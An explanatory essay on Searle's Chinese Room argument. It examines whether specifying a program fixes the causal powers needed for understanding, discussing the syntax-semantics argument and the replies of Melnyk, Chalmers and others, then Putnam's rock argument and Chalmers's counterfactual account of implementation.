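# Whether Specifying a Program Fixes the Causal Powers Needed for Understanding

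## The question and the argument it came from

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) about whether a computer could understand language merely because it runs the right program. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that it could not. He held that a program is a formal set of rules for exchanging some symbols for others, whereas understanding comes from the causal powers of the brain, which the rules leave out. His critics answer that a running program is a physical process in which one state causes the next, so specifying a program also specifies much about causes. This debate tends to confuse two disagreements, one about what a program determines about the machine that runs it and one about what understanding requires.

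### The room

Searle's immediate target was a Yale program, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* identifies as the Script Applier Mechanism, or SAM. Roger Schank and his colleagues wrote it in the 1970s to answer questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the stories do not state. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate it say no. Programs like Schank's gave the same answer because they had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Schank used "understand" in a fairly modest sense, to mean that SAM could build a linked causal chain representing what took place in the story. Searle set out to refute the stronger claim that such a machine literally understands the story and that its program explains how people do. He added that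 Schank himself need not hold this claim.

Searle imagined himself locked in a room, able to read English but not Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese characters, along with English rules for correlating the batches and for handing characters back. The rules are formal, meaning that they identify characters only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the characters he hands back answers, and the English rules the program. In time he follows the rules so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories well, because he understands English. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell that he understood the English stories but had only matched shapes to answer the Chinese questions.

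The idea of a person running a program by hand was already old when Searle used it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces it to Alan Turing's "paper machine" of 1948, a set of written instructions for playing chess that a person could carry out without knowing that the game existed. Searle added an argument, which the same entry reduces to two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is some program for Chinese such that any system running it thereby understands Chinese. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong AI is false. The argument looks valid, but the "system" in the first premise may not be the same thing as the man in the second. The Systems Reply starts from that doubt and credits the understanding to the man, the rules and the paper together.

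In 1980 a program that could converse fluently was hypothetical, and as late as 2001 Robert Damper could dismiss the idea as science fiction. Since late 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, systems built on large language models (programs trained on huge quantities of text) have conversed, written essays and passed professional examinations, and ChatGPT will readily explain the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". The remaining dispute is whether a machine that does these things understands anything.

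### The terms of the dispute

Searle defined strong AI as the claims that a suitably programmed computer literally has cognitive states and that its program thereby explains human cognition. He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for framing and testing hypotheses about the mind. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, he put the strong thesis more sharply, as the claim that any system, whether made of silicon, beer cans or toilet paper, *must* have thoughts and feelings if it runs the right program with the right inputs and outputs. Because of the "must", someone who holds only that programmed computers might, for all anyone knows, turn out to think does not hold strong AI in this sense, and the Chinese Room is not an argument against their view.

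Strong AI is based on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role (what causes it and what it causes in turn) and not by the material that plays the role. A functionalist might say that pain is whatever aversive state bodily damage typically causes in a creature, whether or not neurons are involved. The same kind of mental state can therefore occur in many kinds of material, which philosophers call multiple realizability. This was supposed to be a merit of the theory, since it allows that a Martian with a very different physiology could be in pain. But it also allows stranger candidates, and Searle emphasized these. His examples included water pipes with a man turning the valves, wind machines, and a computer that Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to build from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones. Computational functionalism, the version at issue,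 holds that the relevant roles are roles in a computation.

"Intentionality", the word Searle uses in his abstract, means the property of being about something and has no special connection with intending to do something. Beliefs and desires have it, but anxiety with no particular object does not. Sentences are also about things, but only because somebody reads them that way, so their intentionality is derived. A thought is supposed to be about its object without an interpreter, and philosophers call this kind of intentionality original. The distinction answers an early objection to the Chinese room, that the characters in it are meaningful Chinese. They are meaningful to Chinese readers, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Searle's reply that this meaning is derived and that running the program adds no original intentionality.

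Understanding is narrower, and means grasping what words or thoughts are about. Searle accepted that it comes in degrees. He said he understood English best, then French, then German, and he put his understanding of Chinese at zero, along with the computer's. Consciousness means having experiences at all, and anxiety about nothing in particular seems to be a case of consciousness without intentionality. Whether understanding could occur without consciousness is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one might hold that running a program creates understanding without experience, or that a robot might have the consciousness of a dog but understand no language.

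Searle's argument did not always concern the same mental property. His 1980 paper concerns understanding and intentionality, and mentions consciousness only in passing. By 1990 he was opening with the question whether a machine can have conscious thoughts, and in later work he identified original intentionality with conscious intentionality. In 2010 he said the Chinese Room had demonstrated that implementing a program is not by itself sufficient "for consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that the original argument does not directly support this restatement, and that seems right. The man's failure to grasp what the characters mean does not show that the program produces no experience. Adding that understanding requires consciousness, as Searle came to believe, would not help, because the robot with a dog's consciousness would meet that requirement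 and still understand no Chinese.

### The five propositions

In the abstract of the 1980 paper Searle set out his position in five numbered propositions, which come to this:

1. In people and animals, intentionality is a product of causal features of the brain. (He took this to be an empirical fact, and glossed it as the claim that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality.)
2. Instantiating a program, that is, running it, is never by itself sufficient for intentionality.
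3. The brain therefore does not produce intentionality by instantiating a program.
4. Any mechanism that can produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's.
5. Designing programs is therefore not enough to create intentionality artificially; one would have to duplicate the causal powers of the human brain.

He presented proposition 3 as a strict consequence of 1 and 2, 4 as a trivial consequence of 1, and 5 as a consequence of 2 and 4. The room supports only proposition 2, by describing a case in which someone runs the program but lacks the intentionality.

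The derivation of proposition 3 is valid. If a brain produced intentionality just by running some program, then running that program would be sufficient for intentionality, which proposition 2 rules out. This conclusion excludes little. Searle granted that brains instantiate any number of programs, and that machines can think, since brains are machines. He even granted that a digital computer can think, if "digital computer" means anything we can correctly describe as instantiating a program, but he denied that anything thinks *solely* in virtue of its program.

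Proposition 4 relies on the idea of a causal power, which is what a thing can bring about, or be made to do, in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. Dry salt, for example, has the power to dissolve in water. Proposition 4 does not ordinarily follow from proposition 1, because proposition 1 is about what is sufficient for intentionality and proposition 4 is about what is necessary for it. A match is sufficient to light a stove, but other things that light stoves need not share any of the match's powers except the power to light stoves. Proposition 4 is therefore trivial only if it means that whatever produces intentionality must have the power to produce intentionality.

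Searle seems to have had this reading in mind. In 1990 he wrote that an electric engine must have at least the power output of a petrol engine to drive a car as fast, and that this implies nothing about the mechanism. In the earlier paper he was willing to leave it to science whether Martians, whose brains are made of different stuff, also have intentionality. But proposition 4, read this way, is no evidence against computers. It requires a thinking machine to be able to produce thought, without specifying how the machine might get that ability. Anything in proposition 5 that an advocate of strong AI would want to deny comes from proposition 2.

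The wording also changes between proposition 2, which is about instantiating a program, and proposition 5, which is about designing one. No one thinks that a design or a program listing on a shelf understands Chinese. The candidate for understanding is a machine running the program, and such a machine certainly has causal powers. Searle saw this and tried to say which of those powers the program accounts for. He wrote that the formal properties by themselves have only the power to produce the next stage of the formalism when the machine is running. He added that any other powers belong to the particular machine and are irrelevant to the program, because the same program can always be run on another machine that lacks them.

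### Two questions

The difficulty lies in that exception. The power to produce the next stage of the formalism, at every stage and for every input the program provides for, might be very small or very large. In 2010 Searle treated it as irrelevant. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that the notion "same implemented program" defines an equivalence class specified independently of any particular physical realization. Such a specification, he wrote, necessarily omits "the biologically specific powers of the brain to cause cognitive processes".

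An equivalence class is a set of things that count as the same for some purpose, in this case all the systems that run one program. Its members may differ in material, as padlocks may be brass or steel. But all padlocks have some causal powers in common. Each stays shut until someone turns the right key, and a thing that did not would not be a padlock. So from the fact that a specification mentions no material it does not follow that it fixes no causal powers. Nor does it follow, if it does fix some, that they include the ones a mind needs. Searle's remark covers both points at once, and they are better taken separately:

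- Does a program's specification fix causal powers in whatever runs it?
- Does understanding depend on powers of that kind, which is to say on how a system's states lead to one another and to its outputs?

One can answer either question without answering the other, as some people have. Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers answer yes to both. Dennett holds that programming a thing reorganizes the conditional dependencies among its states, and that this is what could give it a mind, though he thinks it unlikely in practice that anything except an organic brain could run the right programs. John Haugeland agrees that a genuine implementation is a causal process that reliably carries out the program's operations, but adds that real intelligence presupposes a kind of commitment in how one lives. In his 1980 reply to Searle, Jerry Fodor conceded that running the brain's program is not in itself enough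 for having beliefs, and said that the right causal connections to the world are also needed. He did not explicitly say that the program fixes causal powers, but his reply is compatible with that claim.

Searle himself later gave a reason to answer no to the question about programs. In the 1990s he began to argue that computation exists only relative to an observer who interprets something as computing, and that one can interpret anything this way, including the molecules in a painted wall. Schweizer discusses this alongside Hilary Putnam's proof that one can interpret every open physical system as realizing every finite-state automaton (a machine defined by a finite list of states, inputs and outputs and a table of transitions between the states). If Searle or Putnam is right, buckets of water and perhaps stones run whatever program a mind is supposed to run, and we learn nothing about what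 a thing can do from the fact that it runs a program.

| Does a program fix causal powers? | Does understanding depend on powers of that kind? | Resulting position | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Running the right program is enough for understanding | Dennett, Chalmers |
| Yes | No | A program settles how a machine's states drive one another, but understanding needs something further | Searle in 1980, Haugeland, Fodor in 1980 |
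| No | Yes | Understanding is a matter of causal organization, which a program does not secure | None of the writers above |
| No | No | Running a program is a matter of interpretation, and understanding has some other basis | Searle from the 1990s |

Searle belongs in the second row only if the power to produce the next stage of the formalism counts as a causal power, which he grudgingly accepted. None of these writers holds the position in the third row, but it is coherent. A functionalist might think that understanding requires only the right pattern of causes, but that "runs program P" is too loose a description to guarantee that pattern. An engineer who wanted to build a machine that understood would then have to specify its wiring as well as its program.

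Strong AI is true only in the first row, so Searle needs only one "no" answer to reject it, and he has relied on different ones at different times. If his critics show that walls and stones do not run every program, and that a program does constrain what causes what in the machine that runs it, they will have refuted his position from the 1990s. His 1980 position would survive, because he had already granted that a running program produces its own next stage, but denied that this amounts to understanding.

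## What a program specifies

People use the word "program" for at least three things, and a claim that is obviously true of one may be doubtful of another. A short example in Python shows all three. It reads a series of 0s and 1s and, after each digit, outputs 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. Engineers use such checks to catch errors in transmitted data.

```
odd = 0
while True:
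    if read_digit() == 1:
        odd = 1 - odd
    print(odd)
```

These five lines are the program as a text. Anyone can copy the text, misprint it, or replace it with another that does the same job, such as these English instructions: start with a coin tails up, turn it over whenever someone hands you a 1, and after every digit call out "1" for heads or "0" for tails.

Both texts lay down the same four rules, beginning in state A:

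| State | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | A | 0 |
| A | 1 | B | 1 |
| B | 0 | B | 1 |
| B | 1 | A | 0 |

The table is the program as an abstract specification. It fixes which state and output must follow each combination of state and input, and nothing in it refers to voltages, coins or odd numbers. Being state A consists entirely in having these relations to state B and to the inputs and outputs.

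A running process is a series of events in some physical thing. It takes time and energy, and it can go wrong. In a laptop, a 1 causes a memory cell to change its charge, and at the table it causes a person to turn a coin over. Exactly when a physical thing runs a given instruction table needs its own definition, but these cases are clear enough without one.

Only the running process can cause anything. Dennett (1987) pointed out in *Fast Thinking* that a program lying on a shelf cannot even add 2 and 2. In that sense, no program "by itself" could produce a mind, but none could produce word processing either. Dennett suspected that some people find Searle's conclusion obvious because they confuse this trivial point with the much more doubtful claim that no *running* program could produce a mind purely by virtue of being that program.

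### The argument from syntax and semantics

In 1984 Searle gave an argument about programs that does not mention a room. In the form in which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, it comes to this:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax alone neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. So programs alone neither amount to minds nor guarantee them.

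Syntax here means the rules for combining symbols and for deriving some from others, and semantics means what the symbols are about. The second premise is hardly in dispute, since a thought of Vienna is about Vienna. The Chinese Room is usually taken to support the third. But Hauser (1997), in *Searle's Chinese Box*, noticed that when critics challenged the thought experiment, Searle said that it rested on the third premise, which he called a simple logical truth. Using each to support the other is circular, so it matters whether the third premise has independent support.

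Melnyk (1996), in *Searle's Abstract Argument Against Strong AI*, supplied some on Searle's behalf. Suppose that a student who knows no Russian learns which strings are Russian words and how they may combine. The words are labelled "Type A Symbol" and so on, because "noun" and "verb" would reveal something about their meanings. The student could then tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without knowing what any of them meant, and would have only the teacher's word that this was a language. This may show only that nobody can work out the meanings from the grammar, not that the grammar fails to settle them, so Melnyk added an example from logic. A logician can let the letter F stand for "is a fish" in one exercise and "is a fool" in the next without changing any rule for forming or deriving formulas, so the rules do not settle what F means. Similarly, the four rows of the table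 above also describe a hall light that goes on and off with successive presses of a button, if an input of 1 is a press and an output of 1 is a lit lamp.

William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist, rejects the third premise. His theory, which he calls syntactic semantics, holds that a thinker has direct access only to internal representatives of outside things. On this view, we connect a word with its meaning by connecting one internal symbol with another, so a rich enough syntax would include a semantics. This may explain how the word "hamburger" gets attached to a concept, but it is less clear why the concept should be about hamburgers. It seems that one could reinterpret the whole network at once, as the logician does with F, without changing any of its connections.

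The third premise also needs careful wording. It is certainly true that some formal things lack meaning, such as the uninterpreted systems in logic textbooks. But if the premise means only that, the argument is invalid, as Hauser showed by writing it out with P for being a program, F for being formal, M for being a mind and S for having semantics:

- ∀x(Px → Fx)
- ∀x(Mx → Sx)
- ¬∀x(Fx → Sx)
- therefore ¬∀x(Px → Mx)

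One could argue in the same way that not every sparrow is a bird, because sparrows are animals, birds have feathers, and not every animal has feathers. The premises about programs likewise leave open whether the relevant programs are among the formal things that do have semantics. To be valid, the argument needs a stronger third premise, that no formal property, however complicated, necessarily brings semantics with it. If running a certain program is a formal property, it then follows that something could run the program and lack a mind.

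Hauser accepted that this version is valid but denied its first premise. Every copy of a program has the same syntactic form, whether it is running or stored on a disk, and that form is what makes it a copy of that program. So the difference between a running copy and an inert one cannot be syntactic. Running must involve something more than syntax, and running programs are the only ones anybody has proposed as minds.

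### Thinking of Vienna

Melnyk's reconstruction explains how someone might still think the first premise is true of running programs. Suppose we want a machine that thinks of Vienna. According to strong AI, as Melnyk understands it, there is a program P such that, in every possible world, any object that runs P is thinking of Vienna. One possible object that ran P without thinking of Vienna would show that P was not the right program. Searle has to hold that there could be such an object for every program.

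On the account Melnyk attributes to Searle, a program is a set of rules of the form "if the machine is in state S1 and goes into input state I1, it must move to state S2 and go into output state O1", where the states are abstract. A machine runs the program if and only if we can pair each of the program's states with one kind of state in the machine so that the machine's transitions exactly parallel the program's, including the transitions that would have occurred if the inputs had been different. Melnyk did not think the account eccentric, since Haugeland had presented it in a 1985 textbook and William Lycan had called a close relative of it "the going notion".

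On this account, programming a machine only makes its internal states follow one another according to rules, and Melnyk takes this to be what Searle means when he calls programs syntactic. If running P were enough for thinking of Vienna, some state of the machine would have to be about Vienna simply because of its relations to the machine's other states. But these states are symbols, and by the third premise, relations among symbols never guarantee that any of them is about anything. So neither P nor any other program is enough.

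### Recipes and cakes

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, Chalmers (2012) argues that the argument goes wrong earlier, when Searle slides from programs to their implementations. The first premise is true of a program, which is a syntactic object, but the thing that might have a mind is the implementation, which is a physical system. In an electronic computer, "circuits and voltages push each other around" much as neurons do. Chalmers has also made the point with a parody, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

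People make cakes by implementing recipes, so it must be a mistake to suppose that a thing can have only the properties its description has. A recipe is not crumbly, but a cake made from it can be. Similarly, the encyclopedia interprets a light square as 0 and a dark square as 1, and describes a toaster as a device for rewriting 0s as 1s. Nobody thinks this description raises a philosophical problem about how a device that rewrites symbols can make toast.

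Cakes and toast are easier cases than minds, however. A cake is crumbly because of the flour and butter, which the recipe names, and bread turns to toast because of the heat. A program names no ingredients. If a recipe were as abstract as the table for odd and even ("combine A with B until C"), someone could follow it with sand and glue, and the result might not be crumbly. The parody shows that Searle needs more than the fact that programs are syntactic to reach his conclusion, but it does not show that a program, like a recipe, specifies whatever the result depends on.

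A defender of Searle can press this further. According to strong AI, the program alone accounts for the mind, whatever runs it. Searle did not invent this way of talking. According to the encyclopedia, Schank attributed understanding to the computer in the title of a 1978 paper and to the program in its text. A laptop uses voltages to run a program, but a person can run the same program by turning over a coin. If having a mind depended on voltages, strong AI would be false. Its advocates therefore cannot answer Searle by pointing to the electricity in computers. They need to point to something shared by everything that runs the program.

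This refutes only a careless version of Chalmers's reply. The things that run a program share a causal structure as well as a description. Everything that runs the table for odd and even contains something with two states, which one kind of input switches and the other leaves unchanged. The table itself lacks this causal structure because it is never in either state. Chalmers takes a computation to be "simply an abstract specification of causal organization". If he is right, attributing a mind to the program alone means attributing it to the causal organization that every implementation shares.

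Searle's argument can be restated to take account of this, so that it no longer equivocates. The first premise becomes the claim that things running the same program need share only a pattern of causes among their states, inputs and outputs. The third becomes the claim that no such pattern is sufficient for meaning. Melnyk's version is already close to this, because he applies "syntax" to the states of a running machine. But the third premise is now much less secure, because the examples that supported it, Russian grammar and predicate letters, are systems of marks that do not act on one another. The encyclopedia grants that Searle's point is clearly true of the logician's causally inert systems. Chalmers denies the restated premise, holding that the right kind of causation is sufficient for semantics. He argues that if brains get their semantic properties from their causal organization and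 causal relations, implementations can get them in the same way.

The hall light and the error check give the restated premise at least a little support. They have the same pattern of causes inside them, yet one deals with button presses and the other with digits, so the pattern alone does not determine which. But a switch with two positions presumably has no thoughts in either case, so the example falls far short of showing that no pattern, however complex, could be enough.

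### Putting the world into the program

Melnyk's own objection is to the account of programs behind the first premise, not to the third premise. Searle's conclusion is about every possible program, so the account has to be correct for every kind of program. Melnyk offers an alternative that keeps the same rules but adds a condition for running them. The machine's transitions must still parallel the program's, but some of the machine's states, such as its input states, must also have specified causal connections to the outside world. In his deliberately crude illustration, the state that plays the part of I1 must depend by natural law on red objects, and the state that plays the part of I2 on round ones. Similarly, one might specify for the program above that each 1 must result from somebody walking through a door. A hall light with exactly the same transitions would then not be running the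 program, because its 1s come from a button.

If programs can be like this, programming a machine involves more than relating its symbols to one another, and the third premise can be true without undermining strong AI. Searle could try a stronger premise, that relating symbols to one another *and to outside things* is never sufficient for meaning. But this does not follow from the original premise, and neither the Russian grammar nor the predicate letters support it, since both involve only relations between symbols. This view of programs also answers Searle's complaint about critics who would put the computer in a robot with cameras and limbs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said they tacitly concede that there is more to cognition than manipulating symbols. If running the program requires the robot's connections to the world, those critics have not conceded that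 running the right program is insufficient for cognition.

Melnyk argues that his alternative account of a program need only be a reasonable one that Searle has given no grounds for excluding. It does not have to be better than Searle's. This is his reply to the possible objection that he wins the argument by redefining "program." If the notion of a program is vague, Searle has made it precise in the way that suits his argument.

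Melnyk gives several reasons for thinking that the alternative is reasonable. In ordinary use, a program is a set of simple rules that accomplish some task if something follows them strictly, and this idea doesn't require the states to be purely abstract. Searle's account also has a consequence that he himself found absurd. He wrote that on the standard definition the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word-processing program, because some pattern in its molecules' movements matched the program's structure. Melnyk replied that this counts against the definition. He could make sense of a wall running WordStar only by imagining that it had a keyboard and a printer attached, or at least that they could be attached. Perhaps, then, we already expect a running program to have some connection to outside things.

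Searle may have thought he had to accept the standard definition because it was Alan Turing's. Melnyk did not find it in Turing's 1936 or 1950 paper. He read "P1" in the 1936 paper as an instruction to print an expression for the number one, and argued that a machine whose outputs could not stand for numbers would not be computing numbers. He added that Turing did not need the stricter definition. Turing wanted to make precise the idea of calculating by finite means, and for this a machine needed only finitely many states, operations and rules.

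The evidence from Turing is weaker than Melnyk suggests. Chalmers, unlike Melnyk, reads the 1936 paper as defining machines purely by their mechanism. He points out that a randomly chosen set of rules defines a Turing machine even if there is no sensible way to interpret what it does. Even on Melnyk's reading, "P1" concerns what a printed mark stands for. A numeral has no causal connection to the number one, so the instruction is not an example of the kind of connection the alternative requires.

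The wall is a better example, but it gives Melnyk's argument little support. WordStar needs keystrokes, but it doesn't matter who types them or what they are typing about. One could therefore require real inputs and outputs at the edges of the machine without requiring any connection to Vienna. One could also try to exclude the wall by requiring more of its internal transitions.

Melnyk's alternative also has a drawback. A machine could stop running such a program because someone changed what its cables were connected to, even though everything inside the machine continued as before. Melnyk accepts that fewer systems would run such programs but thinks the loss is tolerable. Only some states need outside connections, and many different physical arrangements could provide them.

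Melnyk also concedes that if programs are as Searle conceives them, no program guarantees that whatever runs it has a mind. Searle's argument therefore still works against any advocate of strong AI who accepts that conception, provided the third premise holds for running machines. Melnyk has shown that whether programs are formal depends partly on where we decide the program stops and its surroundings begin. But counting a system's connections to Vienna as part of its program cannot settle whether the right connections and the right internal rules would together be enough for it to think of Vienna.

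### Whether instructions mean anything to a machine

Two other critics looked for meaning in the program's instructions. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, argued in 1988 that Searle was wrong to treat programs as pure syntax, because a program brings about activity in a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that these procedural consequences give any program a "toehold in semantics". This semantics is causal rather than denotational, so an instruction has meaning through what it makes the machine do and need not stand for any object. On Boden's view, the line `print(odd)` has at least the beginning of a meaning because it makes a digit appear on a screen.

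In a similar remark, which Melnyk quotes, Dennett wrote that unless a machine language fixes some of the details, a program is "just a pattern of marks as inert as wallpaper". Melnyk confessed that he did not understand this, but it can be read plainly. The five lines of Python determine the table for odd and even only when a machine handles them as Python. On a machine set up for another language, they might determine a different table, or none. So the text does not specify a process on its own, and it seems fair to look for part of its significance in what it does to a machine.

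Boden's proposal relies on a program's having effects, which is too weak a test for meaning. The encyclopedia notes that the characters in a program are sometimes just switches, which turn a pixel red or make a car change gear. A light switch also reliably makes something happen, but few people would say that it means anything by it. Boden claimed only a toehold, and she could reply that a light switch has one too, but then a toehold is a very small part of understanding. The Chinese Room raises a further difficulty. The man in the room understands his English instructions, but the Chinese characters are still only shapes to him. So even if instructions have meaning for whatever carries them out, the symbols they operate on may not.

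In 2002, Haugeland made the stronger claim that a processor must in some sense intrinsically understand the commands in the programs it runs, because it executes them in accordance with their specifications. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we take its processor to respond to the instructions "as meaningful". This view has some appeal. Overheating can change what a processor does, but we wouldn't say the processor was executing an instruction when it responded to the heat. And if a processor adds when the instruction was to subtract, we call that an error. An error requires a standard of correctness, which the meaning of the instruction would supply.

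But there is an alternative to Haugeland's way of making sense of execution. Chalmers notes that designers make sure a computer runs the intended program by giving its mechanisms the right causal organization, without concern for semantic content. On this view, an error is a departure from the transitions the designers intended. If a machine in state A receives a 1 and stays in state A, it has failed to run the table for odd and even, and we can say so without deciding what the 1 means. Melnyk likewise treats talk of a machine's "following" rules as a mere manner of speaking, and cites Searle in support.

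Searle can welcome this reply to Haugeland, but it also counts against his comparison between a computer and a man sorting characters. The man looks at the shapes, recognizes them and finds the rule that applies. As the encyclopedia points out, nothing in a computer literally reads its data or knows what a symbol is; inside it, millions of transistors change state. Programmers find it useful to describe these changes as operations on symbols. If a computer does not understand even its syntax, then Searle's critics have to explain how it could get to meaning from causes rather than from syntax.

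## When a physical system counts as running a program

Philosophers call the relation between a program and a physical system that runs it "implementation." A program's specification fixes causal powers only if most things don't satisfy it, but the simplest account of implementation seems to imply that a rock can run any program.

### The rock and the wall

On the simple mapping account, a system implements a program if we can pair its physical states with the program's states so that the physical states follow one another as the program specifies. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, defends this account because it adds nothing to the mathematical theory of computation, which does not refer to causes or meanings. *Computation in Context* (2024), which cites Schweizer and Mark Sprevak, grants that the account fits a wide range of computational models but notes that philosophers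 widely regard it as untenable.

Their main reason is an argument that Putnam published in 1988, in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof and replies to it. Take an automaton that has no inputs and just alternates between two states: A, B, A, B. Then take a rock. Putnam held that no ordinary object is ever in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it. Over four minutes, then, the rock passes through four different states, r1 to r4, each of them a range of total states that it occupies during one minute. Now let A be the state "r1 or r3" and B the state "r2 or r4":

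| Minute | State of the rock | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 | A |
| 2 | r2 | B |
| 3 | r3 | A |
| 4 | r4 | B |

The rock has gone through A, B, A, B, as the automaton's table specifies. The same method works for any automaton. For one that runs A, B, C, A, we let A be "r1 or r4", B be r2 and C be r3. Putnam concluded that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite-state automaton. If running some automaton were enough for having a mind, rocks would have minds. Putnam took this to show that computational functionalism cannot be the foundation for a theory of mind.

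Chalmers doubts that there is an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule out "r1 or r3" as a real state of the rock, so he does not argue that it isn't one. That argument would also be awkward because ordinary computers have states of the same kind. The electrons in a memory cell that holds a 1 can be arranged in countless ways, so "holding a 1" is also a long list of physical states joined by "or".

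Searle's claim that a wall was running WordStar is a less detailed version of the same argument. He also concluded that syntax is not a physical feature of anything, so computation is relative to an observer. That could be true even if the wall does not run WordStar. Schweizer (2012), in *Physical Instantiation and the Propositional Attitudes*, points out that "observer-relative" could mean that any interpretation is as good as any other, or only that an observer has to supply the interpretation, which the physical facts may still rule out. The rock and the wall are supposed to establish the first, stronger claim.

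### What would have happened

Chalmers's definition of implementation uses a mapping, as the simple mapping account does, but requires reliable causation as well as a matching sequence. A physical system implements a finite-state automaton if some mapping from the system's internal states, inputs and outputs to the automaton's meets a causal condition for every row of the automaton's table. If the system is in a state that maps to the row's current state and receives an input that maps to the row's input, this must reliably cause it to enter a state and produce an output that map to the row's next state and output.

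The table for odd and even has four rows, so it imposes four such conditions. A careful person with a coin meets all of them. Nobody may ever hand her a 1 while the coin shows heads, but if somebody did, she would turn the coin to tails. These conditions are counterfactual because they concern what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. They also make implementation a matter of causal powers, which a thing has even if it never gets to use them.

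The rock fails even for the two rows it seemed to follow. Had the sun come out at the start of the second minute, the rock might have entered some state other than r2, and Putnam's construction does not guarantee that this state would have counted as B. Putnam did argue that being in A caused the rock to go into B. He imagined a perfect mathematician who could work out what the rock would do next from its current state, the laws of nature, and everything that would act on it from outside during the next minute. Chalmers objects that with all this information one could predict the next state of anything, so the prediction does not show that A reliably leads to B.

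The rock also has nothing to match the rows of the automaton's table that the run did not use. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which alternate if the machine is started in one of them. Putnam's method assigns no state of the rock to C. We could choose one, but we would have no reason to think the rock would go from it into the state we chose for D. Putnam's method matches only a single run of the automaton, and many different automata could produce that run.

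Putnam had anticipated an objection about counterfactuals, and replied that they depend on similarity between possible worlds, a vaguer notion than the one he was trying to explain. But he was thinking of claims such as "if the rock had not been in A, it would not have gone into B". Chalmers needs only the claim that whenever the system is in A, however it got there, it goes into B. This claim has the generality of a law of nature and does not require comparing possible worlds.

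### A clock, a dial and a list

Having refuted Putnam's argument, Chalmers repaired it. The rock's states did not follow one another reliably, so give it a clock, meaning any part that goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it. It also lacked states to match the unused rows, so give it a dial, meaning a part that stays in whichever position someone puts it. Marks on a rock would do for a dial. Each state of the new system is a combination of a clock reading and a dial position, and we can assign the automaton's states to these combinations:

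| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

The system alternates between A and B if the dial is at 1, and would have alternated between C and D if the dial had been at 2. Every row of the automaton's table now holds counterfactually, provided the clock never runs out of readings. So any system with such a clock and a dial implements every finite-state automaton without inputs.

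Chalmers attributes the problem to the automata. An automaton without inputs can only go through one fixed sequence of states until it starts to repeat. He remarks that a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he does, but would not be a cognitive system, because it could not have gone through a different one.

The clock cannot implement an automaton that has to respond to inputs. It moves from 1 to 2 whether it receives a 0 or a 1, whereas a machine that checks for odd and even has to respond differently to each. Putnam accepted that a rock could not implement automata with inputs and outputs, but he claimed that anything with the right inputs and outputs would. Functionalism would then collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, because a system's internal organization could make no difference.

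Chalmers found that this claim is false as Putnam stated it but nearly true. Suppose the system keeps a list of every input it has received and gives the right outputs. In the table of odd and even, we can assign every list with an even number of 1s (the empty list, 0, 11, 101) to state A and every list with an odd number (1, 10, 111) to state B. Adding a 1 to a list in either group produces a list in the other, while adding a 0 never changes the group, so all four rows of the table hold for every possible series of digits. But the list only records the digits, and we supplied the distinction between odd and even when we sorted the lists.

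Implementation is still too easy if a system only has to satisfy the counterfactuals, and the consequences are hard to accept. Chalmers describes an automaton that calculates exhaustively whether each number it receives is prime, then outputs 0 whatever the answer. A device that only outputs 0 will implement this automaton if it also has a dial and a list of its inputs. Similarly, two people disposed to behave in the same way would implement the same automata, however different their brains, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record what happened to them.

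### Automata with parts

Chalmers argues that the real weakness of finite-state automata is that each state is a single item with no internal structure. He replaces these states with lists of values. In the resulting combinatorial-state automaton, a state might be [1, 0, 1], and a table specifies how each component's next value depends on the current values of all the components and on any inputs. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a separate region of the system and the regions affect one another as the table specifies. This is closer to how computers and brains work, since both have many interacting parts.

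A small example without inputs shows how much the parts matter. Three components with two values each have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. A table assigns each state one of the 8 as its successor, so there are 8^8 = 16,777,216 possible tables. Suppose a box has exactly eight physical states and a fixed rule that determines which state follows each one. If we treat the states as unstructured, we can pair them with the 8 states in the table in 8! = 40,320 ways, so the box might satisfy as many as 40,320 of the tables, or about one in 416.

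Now suppose that the box contains three two-position switches and that each component has to correspond to a switch. This requirement doesn't change the physical box, but it leaves only 48 ways to label its states, because there are 6 ways to pair the switches with the components and 8 ways to decide which position of each switch counts as 1. The box therefore satisfies at most 48 tables, or about one in 350,000.

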